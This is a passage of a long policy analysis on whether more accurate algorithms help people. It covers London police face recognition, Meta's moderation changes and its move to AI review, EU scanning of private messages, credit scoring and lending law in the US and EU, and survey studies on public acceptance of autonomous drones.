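Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost on 21 April. The case had little to do with accuracy, as the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) shows. The claimants accepted that police may use live face recognition in principle, but argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use it and whom to look for. The judges found that the policy set clear enough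 limits by restricting the cameras to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be.

The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, and they refused to admit expert reports about its reach and effectiveness. The claimants hadn't challenged the policy as disproportionate or under the public sector equality duty. The ruling therefore establishes that the Met's policy is lawful on the points raised, but not whether scanning millions of people is worth it. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow.

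The Met kept expanding its use of live facial recognition after the ruling. In November 2025 Rowley had said he would be "nervous about the chilling effects" of using the cameras at a protest, but did not rule it out. The Met first used them at a protest in May 2026, during a far-right rally. In June it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

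On 4 November ministers promised a law specifically about face recognition. An independent watchdog will oversee police use and could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The government has also invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

The bias tests deal with errors, but the number of scans will depend more on another promise, that police may use the cameras only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That condition might rule out most deployments in a village, while officers could meet it on almost any afternoon in the West End, where hundreds of thousands of people pass through in a day.

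## Do fewer moderation mistakes make for better content moderation?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reorganised its moderation in 2025 to make fewer mistakes, and by its own count it succeeded. Over the next 18 months, the reported share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic posts tripled, partly because Meta changed how it labels them. Meta publishes enough data on both trends to show what people can miss by looking only at the fall in mistakes.

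### What counts as a mistake

Suppose someone posts a photo with an insulting caption. Software first compares the photo's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of banned images. If nothing matches, a classifier scores how likely the post is to break each of the platform's rules. If any score is above a high threshold, the platform removes the post automatically. If the highest score is middling, the platform may send the post to a human reviewer or demote it, showing it to fewer people. User reports bring other posts to the platform's attention. Authors can usually appeal a removal.

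To measure accuracy, Meta samples the posts it has removed and has people label each one as breaking its rules or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review a post, with a third to settle disagreements, and that labellers still make mistakes. Precision is the share of sampled removals that labellers confirm, so a removal counts as accurate when Meta's labellers agree that Meta's rules required it.

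Until January 2025, Meta banned users from calling gay or transgender people mentally ill. Its revised rules allow it. Removing such a post became a mistake when the rule changed, although the post and its effect on readers were the same. Precision measures how often removals follow the current rule, so Meta could not use it to determine which version of the rule was better.

Removing a post that does break a good rule may not prevent much harm either. Removing a threat after a million people have seen it still counts as correct. The person who posted it may also post it again. Meta let first-time offenders clear a minor violation by completing a short course, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). For these users, an explanation might do more good than another accurate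 removal.

### Meta's 2025 change

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and drug dealing, but that Meta would rely more on user reports for milder violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal.

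Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, was open about the cost: "we're going to catch less bad stuff". An invented example shows how this works. Suppose 120 of 1,000 posts break a rule against bullying:

| Threshold for removal | Removed | Wrongly removed | Bullying posts left up | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 82 | 84 |

Raising the threshold prevents nearly all the wrongful removals but increases total mistakes. The platform no longer wrongly removes posts by 20 authors, but it leaves up 40 more bullying posts for their targets to read. That could still be the right choice if most of the 40 are mild insults, which is presumably why Meta kept searching for the worst material.

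Many people who care about free speech welcomed the change. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised all of it, including looser rules and the end of fact-checking in the United States. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated flagging caused, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

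### Fewer mistakes, or less moderation?

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025 and cut them by more than 75 percent by the summer. A platform can reduce wrongful removals just by removing less, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that Meta's mistakes fell partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

Meta's own figures suggest that SMEX has a point. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide precision figures, more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. Before the change, it had been one or two in ten. If the US was typical, the lower error rate alone would have cut mistakes by half at most. To cut them by 75 percent, Meta would also have had to remove 50 to 75 percent fewer posts. This estimate is rough because the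 figures cover different places and may not count quite the same things. But Meta itself said that it had acted on less content across a range of policy areas.

Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. But people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, and even 0.01 percent of 200 billion would be 20 million wrongful removals. To its credit, Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that this number rises if Meta removes more posts at the same precision.

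### What users saw

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking its rules. Prevalence barely changed in most categories after January 2025, which is the best evidence for Meta's decision. Much of what Meta had stopped removing was apparently harmless or seldom seen. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content. The later figures in this table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

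| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples |
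| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Someone who sees 15,000 posts a month would have seen about 31 violent or graphic ones, up from about 10. It would be unfair to blame the January decision for the whole increase. Meta accepts that its effort to make fewer mistakes raised the figure in the first half of 2025, but because the labelling also changed, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase is real. Some of these posts may also be valuable to the people who see them, for instance as evidence of an attack on civilians.

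Meta measures prevalence, like precision, against its current rules. Once the company permits a kind of insult, that insult no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it shows little about how harm is distributed. If 50 classmates each post one cruel remark about the same girl, the effect on Facebook's prevalence is too small to measure.

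### AI instead of reviewers

In March 2026 Meta began moving to what it calls AI-first enforcement, using newer models that it says can take account of context and slang. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that a model will take over only when it has consistently outperformed the existing system in every test. People will still write the rules and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to go further, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). TikTok is making a similar change, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that hundreds of moderators for the two companies have lost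 their jobs in Ireland and Spain.

In tests, software looking for posts that solicit sex found more than twice as many violations as people did, with a mistake rate over 60 percent lower. Even if removals doubled, wrongful removals would fall by a fifth, which would benefit both people who post and people who don't want to see solicitations. Meta also used language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity and sexual content. The prevalence of such content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre model may be a large improvement for people whose language had no moderation.

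The overall gain is smaller. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. If the 13 percent is a fall in the mistake rate, the number of mistakes will stay the same when the AI makes 15 percent more decisions than the people it replaced. Even if the number of decisions doesn't rise, the total damage will stay the same if each mistake does 15 percent more damage because it takes longer to correct.

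Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that often remove harmless posts, especially in languages other than English. One said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) also reports a worry that software can make mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster than people. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. These employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may affect their views, and a few accounts can't establish a trend. But a test of how reviewers and models judge posts wouldn't measure whether anyone can still be reached when a judgment is wrong.

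Meta is also starting to use AI to help estimate prevalence. If the models that remove posts and the models that measure what is left both miss the same slur, posts containing it will stay up and won't be counted in the figures.

### Is automation unavoidable?

Platforms usually respond to complaints about automation by saying they have no choice. Reviewing 200 billion items a quarter at ten seconds each would take more than a million full-time reviewers. Anyone who wants platforms to find abuse before a victim reports it has to accept some automatic sorting.

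In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie questions the claim that automation is inevitable. A company can use software to find posts that need attention and still leave the decision to people. Gillespie also warns that a low overall error rate can hide the fact that errors tend to fall on already marginalized groups. And if a platform has grown too big for people to moderate it properly, it may simply be too big. That is a fair reply to the claim, but it doesn't much help a moderator at Meta, because the company is unlikely to shrink.

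*Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), by Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach, examines software for moderating copyright, terrorism and toxic speech. It argues that even well-optimised systems could make moderation harder to inspect, complicate questions of fairness and hide the political choices involved. Deciding which armed groups are terrorists is a political choice, but the public sees little to dispute when platforms turn that choice into a shared list of hashes and software blocks each match before anyone sees it. A less accurate system at least causes public arguments, which remind people that somebody chose the rule.

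In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that a platform making millions of decisions will always make some mistakes, so it has to choose which kind it would rather make and should justify that choice in public. A platform might reasonably tolerate many wrongful removals to stop footage of a massacre from spreading, but very few when policing political insults. On this view, Meta was right to discuss its trade-off openly in January 2025. But it has never published its thresholds or explained how many unread threats it would accept for each restored post, so outsiders can't really debate the choice.

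### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe how they use automated moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official language, which could expose a system that works well in English but badly in Maltese. The Act also requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and to have qualified staff supervise how complaints are handled, rather than leaving this entirely to software.

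The Act has no formula for the error rate. One platform can count the removals it reversed on appeal, while another has staff check a random sample. The first will usually report a lower rate because many people never appeal. Both methods measure errors against the platform's own rules, and neither counts harmful posts that the software missed. A company could therefore report a lower error rate after loosening its rules, raising its thresholds or making its appeal form harder to find. The first two changes might make some people better off, but the third would not.

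### Scanning private messages

People have taken the argument from accuracy furthest in a European dispute over private messages. Some companies scan these messages for images of child sexual abuse. Hash matching finds images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse, while classifiers look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that could force providers to scan messages even when they are end-to-end encrypted, which means only the sender and recipient can read them.

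Critics' main objection to scanning was that it amounted to searching everyone's mail without suspicion. The European Commission (2023) replied in an infographic that scanning respects privacy in the same way as spam and malware detection, and that existing tools can be up to 99.9 percent accurate. The comparison with spam is weak because a spam filter protects the recipient, while this software can report the sender to the authorities.

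A classifier's precision in testing can also be misleading, because precision depends on how common abuse images are in the material it scans. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* reports the Commission's evidence that one classifier found 80 percent of the abuse images in a dataset at 99.9 percent precision. It also borrows an example from the European Parliament's researchers, in which people send a billion messages a day and 10,000 of them contain abuse images. The classifier would find 8,000 of these. If its precision stayed at 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag about eight messages a day. But if half of the images in the test dataset showed abuse, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 800,000 messages a day, a hundred for each one it flagged correctly. That is close to the million a day predicted in an opinion piece from Euronews (2023).

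The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2023) concluded that tools for finding known images are accurate, but those for detecting new images and grooming are much less accurate. Wilde (2026) argues in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that a hash-matching tool can be tested against its list, but the error rate for new material can't be established in advance because nobody can assemble a representative sample of images that no one has identified.

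The figures from actual use don't settle much. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects these error rates for 2024:

| Provider | Error rate | How the provider worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that human reviewers rejected, out of all flags |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
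| Yubo | 13% | Grooming alerts on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Restrictions reversed, out of appeals against them |
| Microsoft | – | Too little data |

Meta's rate treats everyone who didn't appeal as correctly flagged. Among the items whose owners did appeal, it restored 2.3 percent.

Even a correct match can implicate the wrong person. Wilde reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked the suspects' accounts and used them to post abuse material. Although the software was right about the images, a prosecutor still had to read every file, in a unit where 13 people handle well over a thousand cases each.

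Supporters have a strong case that scanning protects children. Victims often can't report what is happening to them, and ECLAG (2025), a coalition of children's rights groups, argues that public reporting will never be enough and that detecting new images and grooming saves lives. Reports of grooming concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Someone who thinks scanning prevents even a small share of such abuse may reasonably accept a lot of intrusion. But *Chat control evaluation report*, by Breyer, who campaigns against the plan, quotes the Commission's admission that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

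When software that scans messages makes fewer mistakes, fewer innocent people become suspects, but it still searches the messages of the people it correctly clears, who are nearly everyone. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. The objection to searching the rest does not depend on how accurate the software is. Germany's bar association, quoted by Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, wants searches limited to specific suspects and known material, and only on a judge's order.

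The two sides also disagree about whether the technology could be used for other purposes. ECLAG's *Fact check Top 9 claims made on the Regulation to fight CSA* (2023) maintains that the tools find only abuse material, and that looking for other content would require entirely different tools. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, expects that once scanning is in place, some lawmakers will want to use it for other purposes. EDRi's position is stronger for hash matching, since the software finds whatever is on its list and platforms already use it against terrorist material. Accuracy tests cannot show whether governments would extend the list, because that depends on politics.

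The law is unsettled. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had let companies scan messages voluntarily since 2021. In March 2026, Parliament refused to extend it by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and it lapsed in early April. A new version passed in July. It runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

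Negotiators are still arguing over a permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches limited to specific users and known images, and approved in advance. The two sides had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages, but according to Reuter, a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reported the same day that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, companies may go on scanning unencrypted messages until the temporary law expires.

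## Do more accurate credit scores leave borrowers better off?

More accurate credit scores help some applicants, mainly reliable ones whom lenders used to turn down. But a credit score predicts whether the lender will lose money, and lenders seldom check whether a loan helped the borrower.

### From a risk of default to a price

The gardener's bank refused everyone above a risk threshold. Another lender might accept riskier applicants but charge them more, or lend them less to limit its possible loss.

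The price follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of default, *k* the lender's own cost of borrowing and *g* the share of the loan it recovers after a default. To break even on a one-year loan, the lender has to charge an interest rate of

(*k* + *p*(1 − *g*)) / (1 − *p*)

If the lender borrows at 5 percent and recovers 40 percent of a bad loan, the rates look like this:

| Predicted risk of default | Break-even interest rate | Repayment on $10,000 |
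|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | $10,633 |
| 12% | 13.9% | $11,386 |
| 30% | 32.9% | $13,286 |

The gardener, at 12 percent, could have borrowed the money for her van from a lender that priced its loans this way. But the borrowers who repay cover the losses from those who don't. In the bottom row, 70 percent of the people charged 32.9 percent interest will repay in full. Higher interest also makes repayment harder, so at some point charging more only leads to more defaults, and the lender refuses the loan instead.

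### Two borrowers who both repay

Suppose a courier and a cleaner each borrow $600 and repay $115 a month for six months, or $690 in all. The courier repairs his van and keeps a job he would otherwise have lost. The cleaner pays off an electricity bill, then makes her loan payments by skipping meals and leaving the heating off. If the lender had refused her, the electricity company would have let her pay the bill slowly without interest. The lender records both loans as repaid in full, even though the loan left the cleaner worse off.

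A perfect model would have given both of them a zero percent risk of default. Default is the lender's loss, so it is another target variable that differs from what matters to the people concerned. Default and hardship often go together, since a borrower who stops paying may lose a car or a home and struggle to borrow for years. But someone who borrows for urgent dental treatment and never repays may still be better off than if she had gone without it.

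### Reliable people with thin files

Lenders that use machine learning often say it lets them approve more people at lower prices. This is plausible, because a lender that can't tell applicants apart has to treat them alike. Suppose 100 people with little credit history apply to a bank that accepts a default risk of up to 10 percent, and 20 of them would default. The bank can't tell which 20, so it treats every applicant as a 20 percent risk and refuses them all. If better information separates them into 70 people with a 5 percent risk and 30 with a 55 percent risk, the bank can lend to the 70.

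Blattner and Nelson looked for this problem in the US mortgage market in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), using credit reports on 50 million people. To judge how risky rejected applicants were, they checked whether these people kept up with other debts, such as car loans. Credit scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an AUC 7 to 9 percent lower than for others. In a separate model of lenders' decisions, the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in others' scores.

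By one estimate, making credit scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would come from lenders no longer turning down people who were worth lending to.

This is a strong case for improving accuracy, but mostly through better records rather than better software. Blattner and Nelson tried separate models for each group and advanced machine learning with hundreds of facts from each credit report, but neither did much to narrow the difference in accuracy. Sparse files and other differences in the records explained roughly half of it. A record of rent paid on time might therefore help an applicant with a sparse file more than a more advanced model would. Someone who can't get a loan today also has less of a record to show the next lender, which can prolong the problem.

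Better information can also lead a bank to reject people it would otherwise have lent to. If only 8 of the 100 applicants would default, the bank lends to all of them. If it then learns that 80 have a 4 percent risk and 20 have a 24 percent risk, it will turn the 20 away, although most of them would have repaid.

### Who gains from a better mortgage model?

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2023) compared traditional models of mortgage default with more flexible machine-learning ones. The flexible models predicted better, but Goldsmith-Pinkham reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from them.

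This can happen even if a model has no information about race. Suppose a simple model assumes that risk rises steadily with how much of their credit limit people use. In fact, people who use almost none of it are slightly riskier than people who use some, and a flexible model can pick this up. With invented figures for two groups of 100 people:

| Credit limit in use | Risk, simple model | Risk, flexible model | People in group A | People in group B |
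|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4% | 6% | 15 | 35 |
| Some | 6% | 4% | 70 | 30 |
| Nearly all | 8% | 10% | 15 | 35 |

The simple model gives both groups an average risk of 6 percent. The flexible model estimates every individual's risk more accurately. It lowers group A's average to 5.2 percent and raises group B's to 6.8 percent, because more of group B are at the extremes, where the simple model underestimated the risk. If the lender prices by risk, 70 people in group B and 30 in group A now pay more.

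A flexible model may also partly infer which group a borrower belongs to from a combination of other facts, even if the lender has left group membership out of the data. If that group defaults more often for reasons that don't appear in the data, the lender can then end up charging its members more.

The effect on approvals was more encouraging. According to FinRegLab's summary, Fuster and colleagues found that better predictions would probably increase approvals in every demographic group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a VoxEU column, the researchers say that the unequal effects showed up strongly in interest rates, but that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. These results come from applying the models to past mortgages and simulating lenders' responses, so they don't show what any lender has actually charged. Part of a rise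 in average prices could also come from newly approved borrowers, who might prefer an expensive mortgage to none.

Pricing loans by risk can make borrowers more likely to default. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, a law review article, argues that even idealized credit scores can trap people when lenders price this way, because borrowers with poor records get riskier loans, which make them more likely to default and need another risky loan. Defenders of the flexible model can say that it only removes a hidden subsidy, since people in the middle row used to pay too much, but that defense leaves out the added risk of default.

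Making scores less accurate would also hurt some borrowers. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* considers rules that delete records of past defaults. People whose records are deleted benefit if lenders now think them more likely to repay, but reliable borrowers may get worse terms because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart. A more accurate score can show how much each group costs the lender, but not how much of that cost each group should bear.

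### When does a loan help the borrower?

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) judges lending by what later happens to borrowers' credit scores. For example, if repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the loan raises the score on average only when the risk of default is below 25 percent.

The lender's threshold depends on its profits instead. The gardener's bank stops at 10 percent, but a high-interest lender that earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $150 on each default can make money up to a risk of 40 percent:

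| Risk of default | Expected change in borrower's score | Gardener's bank | High-interest lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +40 | Lends | Lends |
| 12% | +26 | Refuses | Lends |
| 35% | −20 | Refuses | Lends |

The bank turns away the gardener, whose score would probably have risen with a loan, while the other lender makes money from people whose scores fall on average. A more accurate model would move some applicants from one row to another, but both lenders would still have a reason to set their cutoffs in the wrong place for borrowers.

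The paper also considers a bank that tries to raise a disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. It would lend to more of the group and earn less than a bank that only maximised profit, but it would avoid lending to people who were unlikely to benefit. The researchers warn that nobody can foresee what a fairness rule will do to people without modelling these later effects.

A credit score is still a poor measure of welfare, since the cleaner's score would have gone up. The model also treats a refusal as neutral on average, so the gardener's lost work wouldn't count. The paper acknowledges that this assumption doesn't fit cases where being turned down seriously reduces someone's chance of future success.

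### Small loans in Nigeria

A trial in Nigeria measured welfare more directly. The lender offered small loans through a smartphone app and scored applicants on how they used their phones, so applicants didn't need a credit history. Loans were usually due after 28 days, at monthly interest rates of 15 to 22 percent. Critics worry that such loans trap poor people in debt.

For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with the lender to approve a random half of 46,937 applicants regardless of credit score, unless the application raised suspicions of fraud. The other half needed a score above the usual threshold. The size of the first loan offer also varied at random, from about $3 to $36. Roughly three months later, the researchers analysed phone surveys with 1,618 applicants.

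Among people whose scores were too low for normal approval, automatic approval increased borrowing from the lender by about $30. It also raised a measure of well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because people reported fewer symptoms of depression. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or ability to cope with a financial shock, and could rule out large effects in either direction. Larger loan offers made no clear difference. Ninety-four percent of the people surveyed said they didn't regret borrowing.

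The gain in well-being is surprisingly large given that the extra borrowing in Nigeria came to only $86, adjusted for local prices. A review that the researchers cite found that cash transfers averaging $956 on the same basis improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations. Borrowers hadn't yet repaid 46 percent of the credit they had received, so some may have been enjoying the money before they felt the cost of repaying it. Still, the trial is good evidence against the view that these loans usually do serious harm within a few months.

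The lender made the extra loans by setting its score aside, not by predicting better. People with low scores seemed to gain the most, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. If that is right, the lender's use of the score was excluding some of the people whom a loan would have helped most. The lender had its own reason to exclude them, since 23 percent of borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once. Defaulting had milder consequences for them than it would for an American with a mortgage, because the lender charged no late fee and only refused to lend to them again.

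Björkegren and colleagues also discuss studies in Kenya and Malawi that compared people just above and just below a lender's threshold. In Kenya, people who qualified were about 6 percentage points less likely to cut back on spending after a setback, and in Malawi, those who qualified reported somewhat better finances. These studies, too, measure the effect of getting a loan. Scores based on phone data probably helped create this market, since they let lenders assess people with no formal financial history. But to find out whether a *more accurate* score helps, a lender would have to assign applicants at random to an old score or a new one and follow everyone, including the people it refused.

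### Accurate but unfair

Some people object to a score even when they accept that it predicts well. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), by the Stanford sociologist Barbara Kiviat, examines the use of credit scores to set car insurance prices. Policymakers wanted exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", so that someone who fell behind on bills after the death of a spouse or child wouldn't pay more to insure a car. According to a summary in The Society Pages, Kiviat concluded that policymakers objected because the results clashed with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the scores were mysterious.

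A widow with missed payments may in fact belong to a group that makes more insurance claims. Exempting her would make prices less accurate, and other drivers would pay slightly more. The policymakers argued that bad luck shouldn't count against her the way carelessness might. That complaint is different from wanting her case judged individually, and it would remain even if insurers estimated her risk more accurately.

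Kiviat found similar views among the public in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*. In a nationally representative survey, Americans judged how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of information, including web browsing history and how often people move house. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions between them, even when told the data predicted claims or defaults. The public can be wrong about what is fair, but a lender can't assume customers will accept any factor that improves its predictions.

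### What US lenders have to explain and justify

A US lender must give its principal reasons when it refuses an application, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that saying the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at their address long enough.

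In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance applying the duty to give specific reasons to complex algorithms. A 2023 circular, quoted by Compliance Alliance, warned that vague or overly broad reasons would break the law. The agency withdrew both in May 2025 along with 65 other guidance documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal wasn't necessarily final. The duty remains because it comes from the regulation, not the guidance.

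Giving a reason for a denial helps someone like the gardener, who can correct a mistake in her file or pay down a debt before applying again. It doesn't help the cleaner, because the lender approved her.

The rules on unequal effects changed more. Under a longstanding part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender could be liable for disparate impact if a policy that was neutral as written hurt a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. This gave lenders a reason to check their models for unequal effects, but it didn't outlaw accurate models just because they had such effects, since predicting default is an obvious business purpose.

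On April 22, 2026 the agency removed this test and declared that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep checking for unequal effects, because they can still be liable for these under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Mortgages like those Fuster and colleagues studied are therefore still covered, but federal protection for car loans and credit cards is much weaker.

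The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued on October 29 to overturn the new rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

Lenders are also challenging the disparate-impact rule that New Jersey adopted in December 2025. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that they argue the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. They also object that someone challenging a lender could rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. The concern about considering race has some merit, but a lender can often reduce a racial disparity without looking at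 any applicant's race, for instance by accepting more kinds of financial records.

### The consumer's interest in EU law

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a fuller explanation. According to Global Relay, people whom a lender assesses automatically can ask for a meaningful, comprehensible account of the assessment and of how the automated processing works. They can also ask for a person to intervene.

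The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings extra duties. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. Older EU directives already prohibit indirect discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in the supply of goods and services, unless the supplier can justify it.

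The directive also comes closer than US law to making lenders consider whether a loan is good for the borrower. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders must use relevant and accurate information on income and expenses. A lender that asked the cleaner what she spent on food and heating might have noticed that she couldn't afford $115 a month, even if it had correctly predicted that she would pay.

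## What does a reputation for accuracy do to public acceptance and accountability?

People are much more willing to accept a weapon when they hear that it makes fewer mistakes, but they are also more disappointed if it then kills civilians. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from survey experiments about drones. Accuracy can also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the remaining mistakes, in welfare offices as well as in armies.

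### A slightly safer drone

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force suspects a village contains a training camp. The force's commander can send either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose software chooses. The respondents said which drone they would prefer.

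Chance decided what each respondent read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The study reports its results as odds. If 7 people in 100 choose the autonomous drone, the odds are 7 to 93. The shares below the first row are approximate and follow from those odds:

| What respondents read | Effect on the odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | – | 7% |
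| Both drones carry the same risk | Doubled, compared with no information | 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | No significant change, compared with the same risk alone | 16% |
| The remote-controlled drone is modestly riskier | Ten times higher, compared with the same risk | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone is much riskier | No significant change, compared with modestly riskier | 66% |

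The doubling in the second row doesn't hold up under some of the researchers' checks, such as weighting the sample to resemble the US population, but the jump to 61 percent does. Much of the initial reluctance seems to have been a contingent objection, based on the expectation that autonomous drones would make more mistakes. Without any information about risk, 300 other people guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and a remote-controlled one about 37 percent.

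About a third of respondents still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer, so safety concerns did not explain all of the reluctance. People who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this link faded once the drone was even modestly safer.

The promise about accountable officers may have failed because few people were thinking about accountability. Only 8 of the 216 respondents who read nothing about risk mentioned accountability when explaining their choice. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose one. The promise was also only one sentence long, which may have been too little to convince anybody.

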